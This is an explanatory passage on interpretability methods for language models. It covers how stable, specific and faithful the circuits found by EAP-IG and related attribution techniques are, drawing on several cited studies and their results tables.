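A faithful circuit is still poor evidence about the model if a slightly different set of prompts would have produced another circuit. Méloux and colleagues tested for this with EAP-IG in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, on indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement and greater-than. They drew 100 bootstrap samples (random draws of prompts from the original dataset, with repeats), generated new datasets from the same source, and paraphrased the prompts for every task except subject–verb agreement.

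They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They also recorded circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's:

| What changed | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

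Two circuits of 100 edges each with an overlap of 0.561 have 72 edges in common. At 0.79 they have 88.

Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than using new ones did. This is strange because the average scores from two bootstrap samples should differ by about as much as those from two fresh samples of the same size. The datasets may have differed in size or variety. The average for paraphrasing also leaves out one of the tasks, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

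The results varied more with the settings than with the data. In the instruction-tuned Llama, Méloux and colleagues compared seven combinations of scoring method, replacement value and way of averaging over prompts. They measured each circuit's overlap with the median circuit, the most typical of the seven. On the greater-than task, the overlap was as low as 0.086, for a version of EAP-IG that took the median score across prompts. On indirect object identification, the overlap was 0.071 for the method that averages the gradients of only the clean and corrupted prompts.

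The circuits in these comparisons were tiny. The overlap of 0.086 comes from circuits of 10 and 28 edges that share three, and the overlap of 0.071 from circuits of 9 and 6 edges that share one. Many were also unfaithful. On indirect object identification and subject–verb agreement, all seven circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69 percent of prompts, so some of the instability comes from circuits that a faithfulness test would have rejected. On greater-than, most circuits had errors of about 20 percent, so the instability there is more worrying.

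In another test, they created the corrupted prompt by adding random noise to the token embeddings. The selected edges changed with the amount of noise, and in GPT-2 Small the overlap varied most at a noise amplitude of about 0.2.

Méloux and colleagues recommend using at least 100 bootstrap resamples and reporting both the average overlap between the resulting circuits and the relative variation in circuit error. They tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. EAP-IG's average is below that, at 0.561. They also ask researchers to justify their settings, show how changing them affects the circuit, and test more than one kind or strength of corruption.

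### Stable circuits that aren't specific

A circuit can also be stable because it contains parts that the model needs for almost everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for this with EAP-IG and RelP on six tasks and five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the top 10 percent of components (heads and feed-forward blocks) or of individual neurons. They defined the task's circuit as the items selected for at least half the prompts.

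Consistency is the share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity is the accuracy lost from disabling the task's own circuit, minus the average loss from disabling the other five tasks' circuits.

| | Median consistency | Specificity gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
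| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

EAP-IG's component circuits were very stable, but disabling the circuit for one task, such as arithmetic, damaged performance on another task about as much as disabling that other task's own circuit. Feed-forward blocks explain much of this. They made up 93.5 and 98.5 percent of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models. A circuit with ten percent of Gemma 2 2B's components has 23 components, and the model has only 26 feed-forward blocks, so the circuits for different tasks were almost bound to share most of them.

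The test also used a different baseline from the scores. EAP-IG scored components against a corrupted prompt, but Li and Subramani disabled them by setting their activations to zero, which removes general-purpose computation as well as anything specific to the task. They reached the same conclusions when they used average activations instead of zeros, but averages don't match the corrupted prompt either.

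Finer units made the circuits specific but unstable. Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. The circuits also depended on the method used to find them. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 at the component level, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A high overlap between resampled circuits is therefore more informative when compared with the overlap with an unrelated task's circuit, which should be much lower.

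### Recovering a known circuit

The most direct test uses a model whose circuit is already known. *MIB* trained a small transformer, with six layers of four heads, to perform indirect object identification using a specified circuit. It measured recovery of that circuit by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge in the circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen one outside it. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

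| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 |

Integrating one layer at a time improved on a single gradient, but blending the prompts did not. The result was the opposite in the larger models, where EAP-IG-activations had the worst average CMD of the three methods.

Exact patching's AUROC of 0.28 is odd because it means that circuit edges usually rank below the others. Too few prompts are an unlikely cause, since the added noise would pull the AUROC towards 0.5. One possible explanation is a difference in sign convention, as reversing the order would give 0.72, about the same as EAP. Redundant edges could also have little effect when patched alone. Until someone explains the result, it is weak evidence against exact patching.

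For ordinary models, the closest substitute for a known circuit is one that researchers have worked out by hand. The published circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small includes 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. *Beyond Patching* reports that EAP-IG's ten top-ranked heads all belong to this circuit, whereas ten heads chosen at random would include about two from it.

The top ten heads found by that paper's method, spectral circuit analysis, were also all among the 26, although the method doesn't use corrupted prompts. For each of 100 examples of a task, it averages the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights over five paraphrases. It then uses singular value decomposition to find the directions in each layer that these gradients share across examples, and a head scores highly if its weights account for much of those directions. Across twelve tasks, replacing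 the activations of the top-ranked heads with corrupted ones reduced performance about as quickly as it did with EAP-IG's ranking, and sometimes more quickly.

Agreement between such different methods is good evidence that the top-ranked heads matter. But spectral circuit analysis scores only a head's value and output weights, so the agreement doesn't validate scores for queries and keys, where saturation causes the most trouble.

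### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Researchers use faithfulness to choose between circuits, which assumes that the better circuit gets the better score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this assumption on pairs of circuits of the same size. They measured faithfulness by KL divergence on one set of 100 prompts. On another 100, they counted how often each circuit matched the full model's answer or, for the greater-than task, how often it answered correctly. They ran each discovery method up to 30 times per task, with different prompts each time.

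The circuits' average success rates on the second set show a clear benefit from integration:

| Task in a pretrained model | Published circuit | EAP | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 99.0% | 90.5% | 98.1% |
| Greater-than | 99.7% | 95.8% | 99.7% |
| Python docstring completion | 34.0% | 27.9% | 34.5% |
| Completing an acronym | 87.7% | 84.3% | 83.0% |

On ten small models with known circuits, EAP-IG averaged at least 99.7 percent every time, and EAP averaged as little as 25.8 percent.

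But among pairs of EAP-IG circuits for the four pretrained tasks, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the second set in 24.4 percent of cases, compared with 2.5 percent in the small models. In the pretrained models, the average loss from choosing the wrong circuit was only 1.1 percentage points, or about one prompt in a hundred. When circuits are this close, two small samples of prompts will often rank them differently by chance. EAP circuits were misranked less often, in 15.9 percent of cases, perhaps because they differed more in quality.

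Geng and colleagues attribute the wrong preferences partly to the test itself. Replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, so a circuit can score well because it is robust to the replacements. They tested 100 wrong preferences that had persisted on new prompts, drawn from several discovery methods and from both pretrained and small models. Restoring some of the original signals outside the circuits reversed 96 of them. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 percent of the components' outside inputs was enough, typically those of a single component. They tried up to 50 sets of signals per case, so it would help to know how often the same search can reverse a correct preference, but the reversals held on separate prompts, which makes an accidental match less likely.

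### Poor estimates and mechanisms that aren't unique

When circuits differ between runs, the scores may be inaccurate, or accurate scores may be compatible with several circuits. Suppose heads A and B can each supply the answer alone, and the circuit has room for only one of them. As in the earlier example of redundant parts, IG gives each a score of 0.5. Slight differences between samples of prompts then determine which head is selected, so about half the runs select A and half select B. The two circuits have no overlap, and both have a faithfulness of 1. More integration steps won't make the choice less arbitrary, because 0.5 is already the correct score for both heads.

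A circuit with only head A fails a completeness test, because the full model still gives the same answer when A is disabled. Allowing the circuit two heads would make the selection stable, but only patching the heads separately and together can show whether the model needs both or just one.

A saturated query can appear in some circuits and not in others because its estimated score is close to zero. Exact patching shows that the query has a large effect on every sample of prompts, so the error is in the estimate and a better method can correct it.

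Méloux and colleagues also distinguish instability, which their experiments measure, from the lack of a unique circuit. The lack of a unique circuit would cause instability, but noise and approximation error can cause it too. The first check is to patch the disputed edges exactly on the prompts already used. If this settles which edges belong, the estimates were poor. If it doesn't, the next step is to add prompts. If the overlap between circuits then rises steadily towards 1, this suggests sampling noise. If the overlap stays low while each circuit remains faithful, the evidence doesn't favour any one of them, and reporting how often each edge was selected is more accurate than presenting a single circuit as the mechanism.
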